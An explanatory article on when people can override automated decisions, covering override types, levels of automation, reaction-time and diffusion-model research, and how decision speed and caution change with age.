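# Human decision speed, age and time horizons: when people should override automated decisions

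## What is an override, and which time spans decide whether one is possible?

On a motorway, the driver of a suitably equipped car can switch on an automated lane keeping system, which then steers, accelerates and brakes. According to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, the system is in primary control for an extended period and needs no further commands. When the car reaches something it cannot handle, such as roadworks or the end of the motorway, it signals that the driver must take over. The driver has to look up, make sense of the traffic and start steering. If the driver does not respond, the car stops itself. The driver can also take the wheel at any time without being asked, for example because the car is doing something wrong.

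Either way, the driver performs an override, in which a person stops, reverses or replaces an automated decision. People also override machines in cockpits, hospitals and banks, and they increasingly have to override AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions on a computer with little supervision. An override only helps if it comes in time. The car can help by signalling that something needs attention. Without a signal, the driver first has to spot the mistake, and may never do so.

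The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, uses "override" more narrowly. Under its human oversight rules, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14* in July 2026, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, decide not to use the system, and halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. All of these are overrides in the wider sense, since each replaces the machine's decision with a person's.

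### Before, during and after the action

When a person steps in matters more than the legal label. If a machine needs approval before it acts, a person overrides it by withholding approval. A machine may instead announce an action and wait for a limited time, called a veto period, during which a person can object and stop it. Once an action is under way, a person can take over, as a driver does. A person can also reverse some results afterwards.

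Approval and veto look alike on a screen, since both show a proposed action and a button, but they differ in what happens when a person responds too slowly. An action that needs approval is delayed, while an action that can be vetoed goes ahead as if the person had agreed to it. Slowness has the same effect in a takeover as in a veto, because the machine carries on until someone stops it. So a slow decider is fairly safe with an approval button but at a disadvantage with a veto, even when both allow the same number of seconds.

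Reversal is the kind of override that gives a person the most time, but many actions cannot be reversed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the examples of AI agents emailing outsiders, making financial transactions, changing a live database and deploying new code to a running system. It argues that review after the fact cannot be enough when the lasting result of such an action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It calls for confirmation prompts before high-impact actions and for undo functions where technically feasible. An undo function gives the person more time by making the action reversible.

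An override can also be partial. In an example from *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), a woman wants an automated car to turn away from a tree sooner. She can press a button each time the car should change direction and leave the rest to the automation, or she can stand between the car and the tree so that the sensors register an obstacle earlier. The paper defines such an intervention as an unplanned change that is "effective only within a certain time slot".

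### Three time spans

How long that slot lasts, and whether a person can use it, depends on time spans that are easy to run together. One is the time the machine takes to reach its decision. Another is the time window, which runs from the automated decision, or from the first sign that it is wrong, until nobody can prevent its effect any more. The last is the person's response time, which has parts of its own: noticing, deciding and acting. The basic condition for an override is then

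time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time window.

The machine's own decision time does not appear in it.

The window for an override usually closes before the harm arrives. For example, a car travelling at a constant 30 metres per second (108 km/h) will hit a stationary obstacle 100 metres ahead in 3.3 seconds if its automated system fails to react. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 56 metres to stop, so the driver has to start braking within the first 44 metres, or roughly one and a half seconds. A driver who takes two seconds will still crash, but at about 58 km/h instead of 108. The length of the window therefore depends on which outcome the override is meant to prevent. After two seconds, it is too late to prevent a collision, but the driver may still be able to prevent a deadly one.

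One part of a response, such as noticing the problem, can use up all the available time. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005), a lecture on lessons from aircraft accidents, describes an Airbus A320 that flew into a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilot wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the selector was in the wrong mode, so the computer treated the entry as 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent. The crew didn't notice until the very last second, which left them no time to respond.

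On a test flight at Toulouse in 1994, the crew of an Airbus A330 simulated an engine failure seconds after takeoff. The autopilot kept raising the nose to hold a climb rate that it had calculated with both engines running. The pilots realised that something was wrong but could not work out what the autopilot was doing or why. The override worked mechanically, but by the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, the nose was more than 31 degrees up and it was too late to recover the aircraft.

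A machine's fast decision can leave people a long time to override it or almost none. A bank's program may refuse a loan in a fraction of a second, but the applicant can object, an employee can reread the file a week later, and the bank can still lend the money. An override is possible until the loan would no longer be of use, for instance because someone else has bought the house. European data protection law relies on there being time to step in after the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human intervention is the safeguard in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers purely automated decisions. An automatic emergency brake also decides in a fraction of a second, but reversing its decision an hour later is no use. If it has mistaken a harmless object for an obstacle, the car may have lost most of its speed before the driver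 grasps what is happening, and the driver behind may already be too close to stop.

Between these extremes, designers often choose the window, by choosing when to warn. Inagaki compares several systems:

- An enhanced ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots to terrain ahead, gives a caution some 40 to 60 seconds before a possible impact and a more urgent warning at 20 to 30 seconds.
- The collision avoidance system that airliners use against each other, known as TCAS, tells a pilot to climb or descend when the closest approach is 15 to 35 seconds away, and the pilot should respond within 5.
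- A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before the crash.

Of the people compared here, private drivers have the least time to override and the least training. Airline pilots practise their responses, and Inagaki warns designers not to assume that drivers have comparable skills.

Machine speed matters indirectly, because a machine that decides faster can give a person more decisions to check in the same period, leaving less time for each even if no deadline changes. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with expertise in psychology or computer science to check how an AI system had graded student tests. No single grade was urgent, but participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every test, and found the approach ineffective and frustrating.

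Meeting the time condition does not guarantee a good override. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that approval is largely a formality unless reviewers can see the relevant evidence, have long enough to judge it, and are both allowed and able to change what happens. Faas and colleagues rely on an account by Sterz and colleagues that does not list time. In that account, effective overseers have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, are in control of their own conduct (a drunk or exhausted person is not) and want to do the job properly. Time is implicit in the first two conditions, since the means to intervene expire and knowledge takes time to acquire.

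*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the overseer is able to act, which covers authority, skill, willingness and a correct grasp of the situation, from whether the circumstances, including urgency, make an intervention feasible. This separation seems better because training can't solve the problem of a fully competent and motivated overseer who has only half a second to intervene.

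### The scale of levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-step scale of how much room an automated system leaves for a person, partly to counter the idea that a system is either automated or it isn't. The scale runs from the person doing everything to the computer acting and ignoring the person. Inagaki's version has an extra step, 6.5, which he and two colleagues introduced in 1997. The right-hand column shows the openings each step leaves for a person, based on the step's wording.

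| Step | What the computer does | Where a person can still intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Everywhere, since the person does the whole task |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | By choosing any option or none |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | By choosing among them or looking beyond them |
| 4 | Suggests one option | By ignoring the suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | By withholding approval |
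| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | By vetoing before the time runs out |
| 6.5 | Tells the person what it is about to do, and does it | Only by taking over during the action or reversing it later, if the system permits either |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Mostly by reversing the result |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | By reversing the result, if the person thinks to ask |
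| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | By reversing the result, if the person finds out |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nowhere within the system |

For overrides, the important dividing line comes after step 6, the last step at which a person can prevent the action from starting. Inagaki added step 6.5 for emergencies in which even a short veto period would be too long. At this step the computer acts without asking permission but announces the action. Anyone who then has to take over can respond faster because they don't have to work out what the machine is doing. The pilots at Toulouse lacked this information.

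A system can also change levels while it runs. Inagaki's example is an automatic ground collision avoidance system for combat aircraft. When the aircraft is heading for the ground, the system warns the pilot to pull up. This is a suggestion, so the system is at level 4. If the pilot pulls up hard, the system does nothing more. If the pilot does not respond, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre, which raises it to level 6. The warning then has served as a kind of veto period, in which not responding counts as consent. Whether a machine should have this authority when time is short is a separate dispute.

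Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, though its makers had never intended it to. It also uses one number to cover several functions. TCAS gathers and analyses information almost entirely by itself but leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot, so it ranks high on some functions and low on another. The scale also doesn't specify any durations. Step 6 allows a "restricted time to veto", but if that time is shorter than the person's response time, the person cannot use the veto. ICRAC is a committee of experts that campaigns for limits on military robots. Its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* reject a short veto period for attacks because, in the committee's view, it leaves no room for doubt or deliberation and strengthens automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

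### Seconds to respond and years to look ahead

So far, time has meant a resource that can run short. *A timely account of the role of duration in decision making*, a review of the psychology, discusses time both in this sense and as the subject of a decision. Someone who weighs a benefit in ten years against a burden today is deciding about time, but may not be short of it.

Suppose software in a clinic recommends a screening test to a woman of 85. The test is unpleasant, and its benefit would appear in about ten years. She has weeks to answer, so her response time matters much less than her time horizon, meaning how far ahead she looks or how long she expects to live. If the recommendation suits a patient with thirty years left to live, she may have a good reason to reject it, even though the software is right about the disease.

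Age is relevant to both meanings, which the psychologist Corinna Löckenhoff brought together in a 2011 review, *Age, Time, and Decision Making*. The review covers how quickly people of different ages process information and reach decisions, how well they estimate durations, how they picture the future and weigh later rewards, and how much time they feel they have left in life. Löckenhoff joins these subjects because any meaningful choice takes place in time and also requires a judgement about future outcomes and preferences. Studying only mental speed or only time horizons would therefore miss part of how age affects decisions.

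She writes about ageing and choice in general, so applying her work to automated decisions is an inference. The inference is useful because age can make overriding a machine both harder and more worthwhile. An older person's longer response time makes it harder to override within a short window, but their shorter time horizon can give them a stronger reason to do so, usually in decisions where the window is long.

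## How fast can a person notice, decide and act?

Pressing a button when an expected light comes on takes about a quarter of a second, while judging whether a bank was right to refuse a loan can take an hour. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, put both kinds of act on one scale in his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). An act at each level takes roughly ten times as long as one at the level below, because it consists of several smaller acts. Nerve cells and their circuits work in thousandths and hundredths of a second. In what Newell called the cognitive band, the simplest deliberate act takes about a tenth of a second, a small mental operation about one second, and a short self-contained task, such as correcting a sentence on a screen, about ten. Above it he placed a rational band of minutes to hours, in which people gather facts and reason towards a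 goal, and a social band of days to months.

These figures are only orders of magnitude, but they rule out some overrides. If a person needs minutes to judge an action, a bigger stop button won't help them do it in one second.

### Reacting and choosing

In a simple reaction, a person knows which signal is coming and has only one response to give. The Model Human Processor, which Newell had earlier developed with Stuart Card and Thomas Moran, divides this reaction into about 0.10 seconds to perceive the signal, 0.07 to decide and 0.07 to move, or 0.24 in total. *Interactive Inference* (2025) describes the model as a set of heuristics for predicting how people perform simple computer tasks.

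Choosing takes longer. In 1885 the German researcher Merkel had people rest their fingers on ten keys and lift the finger that matched a numeral, with 1 to 5 for the right hand and I to V for the left, as *Information Theory and Cognition* recounts. William Hick took up the question in 1952 with up to ten lamps that lit in random order. Response time rose with the number of options, but each extra option added less than the one before. In its usual modern form, Hick's law is

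response time = T₀ + b · log₂(N),

where N is the number of equally likely options and b is the time added each time N doubles. According to *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes*, the constant T₀ can absorb whatever does not depend on N, such as sensory delay, movement and a minimum decision time.

A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, a choice among four carries two bits, and a choice among eight carries three. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people in such experiments process about 5 bits per second, so b, the time per bit, is about 0.2 seconds. If the fixed delay T₀ is 0.24 seconds, a person needs about 0.44 seconds to choose between two options and 0.84 seconds to choose among eight.

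Ray Hyman extended the result by varying how likely each signal was. A rare signal carries more information than a common one, and people respond to it more slowly. This matters for overrides because serious machine errors are often rare. A signal with a probability of one in a thousand carries about 10 bits, which at 0.2 seconds per bit would add two seconds. That calculation goes far beyond what Hick and Hyman tested, so the two-second figure is much less certain than the slowing itself.

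*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that practice weakens the law until, in well-trained people, the number of options no longer affects how quickly they respond. This is one reason for an emergency stop to always be in the same place and use the same movement.

Psychologists also dispute what the law means. Hick read it as the capacity of a communication channel. Donald Laming, quoted in *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior*, objected that Shannon's theorem about channels depends on coding many messages together, whereas a person in these experiments handles one signal at a time. This objection doesn't undermine the measurements, which can be explained without a channel. *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* reproduces the same logarithmic curve with a model in which a person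 gathers evidence until there is enough.

### How a choice builds up

The best-known model of that kind is the diffusion model, which describes quick choices between two answers, such as sorting words by pressing a left or a right key.

1. The person sees and reads the word. No evidence for either answer has built up yet.
2. Evidence starts midway between two thresholds, one for each answer. The distance between the thresholds is a, the person's decision caution.
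3. In each small step of time dt, the evidence moves by v·dt plus a random amount with variance dt. The drift rate v is the average speed towards the correct answer, and the random part can push the evidence either way.
4. When the evidence reaches a threshold, the person has decided. If noise has carried it to the wrong threshold, the decision is an error.
5. The finger presses the key.

The first and last steps make up the non-decision time. Setting the noise to 1 fixes the units, so v is a signal-to-noise ratio, as *Semantic influences on object detection* explains.

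With a start midway and no variation in the parameters from one trial to the next, two short formulas follow. Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove (2025), in *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy*, give them in an equivalent form:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−av))

mean decision time = (a/2v) · tanh(av/2)

Evidence starts a/2 from each threshold and reaches the correct one with probability P, so on average it ends (a/2)·(2P − 1) closer to the correct threshold than it started. Dividing that distance by the average speed v gives the mean time, which matches the second formula because 2P − 1 = tanh(av/2).

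Von Krause, Radev and Voss (2022), in *Mental speed is high until age 60*, fitted the model to data from almost 1.2 million people who took an online test. Participants sorted words and pictures into categories by pressing one of two keys. In the harder half of the test, drift rate averaged 1.58, decision caution 1.91 and non-decision time 0.38 seconds. All three differ with age, but not in the same way. Multiplying average decision caution by average drift rate gives 3.02, so accuracy is 1/(1 + exp(−3.02)), or 95%. Mean decision time is 0.604 × 0.907 = 0.55 seconds, and adding non-decision time gives a mean response time of 0.93 seconds.

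The measured mean was 1.00 seconds. Part of the gap arises because the formula is nonlinear. Low drift rates add more time than high ones save, so a hypothetical person with average values would be faster than real people are on average. In the easier half of the test, the formulas give 0.80 seconds, compared with a measured 0.86.

What happens if the same person becomes less cautious, or the evidence gets worse? The table keeps non-decision time at 0.38 seconds.

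| Case | Drift rate | Decision caution | Mean response time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample means | 1.58 | 1.91 | 0.93 s | 95% |
| Caution halved | 1.58 | 0.955 | 0.57 s | 82% |
| Caution doubled | 1.58 | 3.82 | 1.58 s | 99.8% |
| Drift rate halved | 0.79 | 1.91 | 1.15 s | 82% |
| No useful evidence | 0 | 1.91 | 1.29 s | 50% |

Halving caution saves 0.36 seconds but raises the error rate from 4.7% to 18%. Doubling it adds 0.65 seconds and removes most of the original 4.7%. In this speed-accuracy trade-off, each additional unit of time prevents fewer errors. Experiments with hard deadlines show a similar pattern, according to *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*.

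Someone who oversees a machine can make such errors in two ways, by letting bad decisions through or by stopping good ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 automated decisions are bad and the overseer judges each decision with 82% accuracy. The overseer then stops about 8 of the bad decisions and about 180 good ones. At 95% accuracy, the overseer stops about 46 good ones.

The last row of the table uses a limit that *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) gives for a drift rate of zero, which means the person has no useful evidence. That person takes longest to decide and does no better than a coin toss. An opaque machine could put its overseer in that position, and more speed would not help. Better evidence raises the drift rate, which makes the person faster and more accurate.

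The mean response time is also a poor guide to whether a person will meet a deadline. With the sample's average parameters, 38% of responses take longer than the mean of 0.93 seconds. The window must be about 1.7 seconds long for 95% of responses to arrive in time. Halving caution reduces that to about 0.9 seconds but increases errors, as shown above.

Someone who expects the machine to be right may start nearer to "accept" than to "override". If the machine is wrong and the evidence starts only a quarter of the way from "accept" to "override", the average person in the sample would reach the correct answer 78% of the time, instead of 95% with a midway start. The 78% figure comes from applying the model to an override and was not measured in the sorting test.

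Brain studies give some support for the model's parts. *Integrating computational modeling, neuroimaging, and neuromodulation to decompose perceptual decision-making* (Udoratina, Maksimenko and Gordleeva, 2026) describes recordings from monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots. Cells in one region fired faster and faster as evidence accumulated, and electrical stimulation there biased the animals' choices. In people, harder tasks mainly lower the drift rate and instructions to hurry mainly lower caution, as expected if the parameters mean what their names suggest. However, Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove cite studies in which a change meant to affect one parameter also moved another. The model also covers only a single quick choice, not a decision in which someone reads a file, looks something up and changes their mind.

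### Noticing something unexpected

In all of these experiments, the person is waiting for the signal. Marc Green reviewed braking studies in a 2000 paper and found that expectation made a large difference. Drivers who knew when and where a signal would appear got a foot onto the brake in about 0.70 to 0.75 seconds. Drivers took about 1.25 seconds when the signal was ordinary but unannounced, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds when it was a surprise, such as something moving into their path.

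A surprised driver would therefore need all the available time in the earlier example of a car heading for a stationary obstacle. These drivers were driving manually, and people usually need longer when the car has been driving itself.

An unexpected event may also go unnoticed. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, viewers counted the passes in a film of a basketball game, and about half missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. Zheng and Meister connect it with the illusion that we see a whole scene sharply, which arises because any part becomes sharp as soon as we look at it. An overseer with twelve panels on a screen may likewise feel that they see all twelve sharply.

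Unlike a simple reaction, noticing has no typical duration. A study that reports response times only for people who noticed leaves out the worst cases.

A second task also has to wait if it arrives while someone is still choosing a response to the first. This effect is called the psychological refractory period. An operator who is dealing with one alarm therefore responds late to another, even if they heard it at once.

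### Weighing a case with several facts

Deliberation has no standard duration either, but it takes at least as long as reading the material. According to Zheng and Meister, people read English at about 28 to 45 characters per second, so a page of 3,000 characters takes 67 to 107 seconds. Comparing the facts on it takes more time. Speed readers can go faster, but they understand less.

The people who checked graded tests for Faas and colleagues had less than 15 seconds per answer. At normal speed, reading roughly 400 to 650 characters would take all of that time and leave none to judge the grade.

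Thinking about the facts adds to this time because people mostly think about one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although considering several at once would help them greatly under a time limit. A reviewer who must compare a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history will probably also go through them in turn.

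*Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for work with AI agents, offers a way to estimate the time that communication takes. If I is the total information exchanged in bits and α is the share that goes from the person to the agent, then

exchange time = αI/ρ_in + (1 − α)I/ρ_out,

where ρ_in is the rate at which the person can express things and ρ_out the rate at which the person can take them in. Suppose an agent explains a proposed action in 2,000 characters and the person types a reply of 50. At one bit per character, with reading at 35 bits per second and expert typing at 10, reading takes 57 seconds and replying takes 5. A faster keyboard would hardly help, while a shorter explanation would, provided it kept the facts that the person needs. Judging the explanation comes on top, and the formula has no term for it.

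### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister argue that human behaviour in general runs at about 10 bits per second. In their calculation for typing, an expert types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because the text so far makes the next letter easy to guess. That gives a rate of about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, which they can't guess.

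Slow fingers might explain this result, so the two neuroscientists looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, which gives 65/5.5 = 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards reached about 18 bits per second, and one who memorised strings of ones and zeros reached about 5. Their survey also includes higher rates, such as 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. "About 10" is therefore a rough centre of a range from 5 to 50.

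Several of the people who produced these numbers are champions. The New York Times (2024) reported that the average volunteer in a Finnish typing study typed 51 words a minute. By the same arithmetic, that is a little over 4 bits per second.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told the newspaper that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would give a far higher rate, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. The conscious rate is the relevant one for most overrides, such as spotting a wrongly refused loan. But much of the skill in steering out of a skid consists of fast, practised corrections that the estimate does not count.

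Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the measure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. When someone turns a Rubik's cube, for example, it counts the decision about which face to turn but not the many fine finger adjustments. All existing estimates also come from people acting through an ordinary body, so Jiang leaves open whether a faster stream of plans runs inside the head. The cube inspection weakens the idea that movement is the bottleneck, but it cannot exclude such a stream, because the competitor still has to show afterwards what they took in. A faster stream would help an override only if it led to an earlier decision.

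The rate of 10 bits per second is a poor guide to how long a single decision takes. Accepting or overriding is a choice between two options, so it carries at most one bit and should take a tenth of a second at that rate, yet people in the sorting test took about one second. They spent most of that time reading the word, accumulating evidence and moving a finger, which add no bits to the answer. The estimate is more useful as a warning about how much information a person can use. By Zheng and Meister's figures, one eye can take in about 1.6 billion bits per second, so putting information on a screen does almost nothing to ensure that a person uses it.

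### Why laboratory times are a lower limit

In the test that von Krause and colleagues analysed, participants made 60 choices in a row in each half. They knew that a word or picture was about to appear, that one of two keys was correct and which categories belonged to each key. They had to correct each wrong answer, so they learned of every mistake at once. The researchers left out people who did worse than chance and people who often answered in under 0.3 seconds, since such fast answers suggested carelessness.

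A person overseeing a machine has few of these advantages. Nobody tells them when the next error will come, or whether there will be one today. They may have to find the evidence and work out the possible responses themselves. The pilots at Toulouse, for example, had to find out what the autopilot was doing before they could choose a response, a step that people in a laboratory test don't have to take.

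Experiments measure decision time from when the evidence appears, but the time window for an override may start when the machine makes its mistake. Several seconds can then pass before the person starts to accumulate evidence. That evidence may also be weaker than a clearly printed word, which lowers the drift rate in the diffusion model.

People can respond faster than the 0.93-second limit if they accept more errors, and a practised response to an obvious signal can be almost as fast as a simple reaction. Training and good alarms can bring some overrides closer to laboratory conditions. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, brings pilots much closer to those conditions, but it still allows them five seconds, about five times the average in the sorting test.

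## How does decision speed change with age?

The people who took the sorting test were 27 years old on average. A pilot, doctor or loan officer with the authority to overrule a machine may be twice that age. For decades, most psychologists would have expected such a person to be slower at every step of a decision, an idea they call general slowing. Salthouse (1996), in *The Processing-Speed Theory of Adult Age Differences in Cognition*, argued that many mental operations take longer as adults age, and that this slowing also makes thinking worse in two ways. Under the limited time mechanism, a person spends so long on the early steps that no time is left for the later ones. Under the simultaneity mechanism, the results of the early steps fade before the person can use them. A slow reader of a loan file might run out of time before comparing income with debts, or might forget the income by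 the time they reach the debts.

Von Krause and Radev note that response times in simple tasks lengthen in a nearly straight line from the age of 20 or 30, whether researchers compare people of different ages or follow the same people for years. This slowing is associated with lower scores on other mental tests. *Mediation of Adult Age Differences in Cognition by Reductions in Working Memory* reports three studies of 672 adults between 20 and 84. Age differences in cognition became much smaller once the analysis held constant people's working memory and the speed at which they compared items. Jin, Ji and Peng (2019), in *The Relationship Between Cognitive Abilities and the Decision-Making Process*, measured this kind of speed by giving people 90 seconds to judge whether pairs of digit strings were the same. Students with an average age of 22 got 30 pairs right, and people with an average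 age of 64 got 16, though the students also had nearly four more years of schooling.

This evidence is hard to interpret because a response time combines mental speed, caution, and the time it takes to see and move. In *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence*, von Krause, Lerche and colleagues (2020) separated these parts in 123 people aged 18 to 62, who did 18 tasks and an intelligence test. Response times statistically accounted for 80% of the link between age and intelligence scores, much as Salthouse's theory predicts. But when the researchers split response times using the diffusion model, non-decision time accounted for the link, and drift rate, the measure of mental speed, did not. Part of the reason may be that the intelligence test had strict time limits and some of its tasks required fast handwriting.

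### What changes before 60, and what changes after

Results from the sorting test can be split the same way for almost 1.2 million people aged 10 to 80. Von Krause and Radev estimated the ages at which each trend changes direction or pace. The figures below come from the harder half of the test.

| Measure | Turning point in youth | Through adulthood | In old age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Shortest at about 19 | Rises 6 ms a year until 62 | Rises 22 ms a year |
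| Drift rate | Rises steeply until 24, then slightly until 30 | Roughly level until 60 | Falls 0.020 a year |
| Decision caution | Lowest at about 18 | Rises 0.011 a year until 65 | Rises 0.021 a year |
| Non-decision time | Shortest at about 15 | Rises 0.002 s a year | Continues at the same rate |

People therefore start to respond more slowly at about 20, but on this evidence their mental speed hardly changes until about 60. Between those ages, they slow down because they want more evidence before they answer and because they take longer to see and to move. The pattern was similar in the easier half of the test, although caution increased more slowly after 40.

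From age 20 to 60, the yearly changes add up to a rise of 40 × 0.011 = 0.44 in caution and 40 × 0.002 = 0.08 seconds in non-decision time. If a 20-year-old starts with the sample's average values, caution rises from 1.91 to 2.35 while drift rate stays at 1.58, and the diffusion model then gives an increase in mean decision time from 0.55 to 0.71 seconds. Adding the 0.08 seconds of non-decision time brings the total slowing to 0.24 seconds, which matches the measured slowing of 6 ms a year over 40 years.

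The same steps extend the example to age 80. Drift rate falls by 0.40, caution rises by another 0.37 and non-decision time by another 0.04 seconds. With these changes, the model gives a further slowing of 0.39 seconds, compared with a measured 0.41 seconds.

| Age | Drift rate | Decision caution | Non-decision time | Mean response time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.58 | 1.91 | 0.38 s | 0.93 s | 4.7% |
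| 60 | 1.58 | 2.35 | 0.46 s | 1.17 s | 2.4% |
| 80 | 1.18 | 2.72 | 0.50 s | 1.56 s | 3.9% |

The close match shows that the account is internally consistent, but can't independently confirm it because the researchers estimated the parameters from the same response times.

Two thirds of the slowing before 60 comes from caution, which reduces errors. The 60-year-old in the example makes about half as many as the 20-year-old. At the 20-year-old's error rate, the 60-year-old would respond in 1.01 seconds, only 0.08 seconds slower than the 20-year-old. Between 60 and 80, the drop in drift rate alone would add 0.17 seconds and raise errors from 2.4% to 5.9%. Additional caution adds another 0.18 seconds and lowers errors to 3.9%, so the 80-year-old is both slower and less accurate than the 60-year-old.

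A quarter of a second matters more when there is less time to respond. A car at 108 km/h covers about seven metres in that time, which can be the difference between hitting an obstacle and avoiding it. An airline pilot with five seconds to respond to a collision warning would hardly notice the difference, and a loan officer with a week to decide wouldn't notice it at all.

### How secure is the level stretch?

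All of these figures come from a single task, a race implicit association test, which psychologists use to measure how strongly people connect racial groups with "good" and "bad". Each of the two keys stood for both a racial group and one of those values. Drift rate in such a test partly reflects the strength of these associations as well as mental speed. Von Krause and Radev found the same rise, level stretch and fall among men and women, people with and without a degree, and people born inside and outside the United States. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but it might differ in another task.

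The participants were also self-selected, and an 80-year-old who seeks out an online psychology test is probably not typical of that age. The sample included only 169 people aged 80. The study also excluded nearly 79,000 people who made no mistakes, because part of the analysis could only be done with data that included errors. If very careful people who make no mistakes are more common at older ages, the study understates how much caution rises with age.

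The data date from 2016 to 2018, so the 60-year-olds were born in the late 1950s and the 20-year-olds in the late 1990s. Some of the difference between them may be due to schooling or growing up with computers rather than ageing. *Selective review of cognitive aging* (Salthouse, 2010) lists the mismatch between comparisons of different age groups and studies that follow the same people as one of five major questions in the field.

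Results from other tasks are less consistent. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* (Theisen, Lerche and colleagues, 2020) pooled 25 samples with 1,503 people and compared adults of about 21 with adults of about 70. The gaps are given in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals differ. Older adults had much longer non-decision times (by 1.67 standard deviations) and were more cautious (by 0.73). Their drift rates were lower in perceptual tasks (by 0.61) and memory tasks (by 0.33), but higher when deciding whether a string of letters was a word (by 0.62). There were signs of publication bias for all three parameters, meaning that studies with unremarkable results may be missing, so the true gaps could be smaller.

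Comparing only students with pensioners can also hide changes at the ages between them. Based on the slopes in the sorting test, drift rate is still rising at age 20 and returns to the same value at about 67. A study that tested only those two ages would find no difference in drift rate and miss the higher values between them.

The decline may begin before 60. In the 2020 study of 18 tasks, fitting curves instead of straight lines suggested that drift rate in many tasks peaks at around 30 and then falls. This evidence is weak, because the study had only 123 participants, half of them students. *Age-related processes impacting cognitive processing speed across an older adult cohort* (Sanches, Cryns and colleagues, 2026) summarises a larger study by Kelber and colleagues, which tested 1,800 people aged 21 to 80 on a task in which they had to resist a misleading cue. Drift rate fell with age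 there too. In their own study, Sanches and colleagues tested neurologically healthy people aged 53 to 95. Older participants had lower drift rates when recognising emotions and remembering words, but not when choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

Brain recordings raise the most awkward objection. The standard fit uses only response times and errors to divide any slowing between drift rate, caution and non-decision time. Udoratina and colleagues describe a study in which this fit showed no age difference in drift rate. When the experimenters set the level of caution from electrical signals in the brain instead of estimating it from behaviour, they found that the older adults had gathered evidence more slowly.

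Research on a brain signal that rises as a person gathers evidence points in the same direction. *Broadscale dampening of uncertainty adjustment in the aging brain* reports that this signal rises less steeply in older adults when they know what to look for, and that people with a steeper rise also tend to have higher drift rates. *Evidence Accumulation Rate Moderates the Relationship* reports that older adults have lower drift rates and are more cautious, but do not differ in non-decision time. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in the sorting test before age 60.

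The claim that mental speed holds level until 60 is the least certain of these findings, and may be true of some tasks but not others. The rise in caution has much broader support. Udoratina and colleagues found it in most of the studies they reviewed, and another review, *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, calls it a more or less consistent result. The strong form of general slowing, in which every mental process slows together from early adulthood, fits none of these findings very well, and it conflicts with the higher drift rates that older people show when they recognise words.

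### Choices with several facts

An overseer rarely sorts single words. To study decisions that require weighing several facts, Jin and colleagues showed participants a grid of five options, such as doctors, with five facts about each. Participants had to click on a fact to see it.

When the choice was important to them, the students took 20 seconds on average and the older adults took 56. When it was unimportant, they took 17 and 57 seconds. In the important choices, older adults opened cells 21 times and students 16, counting repeat views of the same cell. But most of the gap in time came from the length of each view, which averaged 2.9 seconds for older adults and 1.3 for students. At these rates, a student could make about 60 such choices in 20 minutes and an older adult about 21.

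That is a gap of 36 seconds, whereas we would expect a quarter of a second based on the sorting test. Some of the gap has nothing to do with ageing. The groups differed in education and faced slightly different choices, since the students' important decisions included a career plan and the older adults' included a doctor. People who are less used to a mouse would also lose time on every click. Still, it would take a lot of such differences to explain nearly all of the gap. The sorting results don't scale up to deliberation, so they are a poor basis for setting a time window for reviewing case files.

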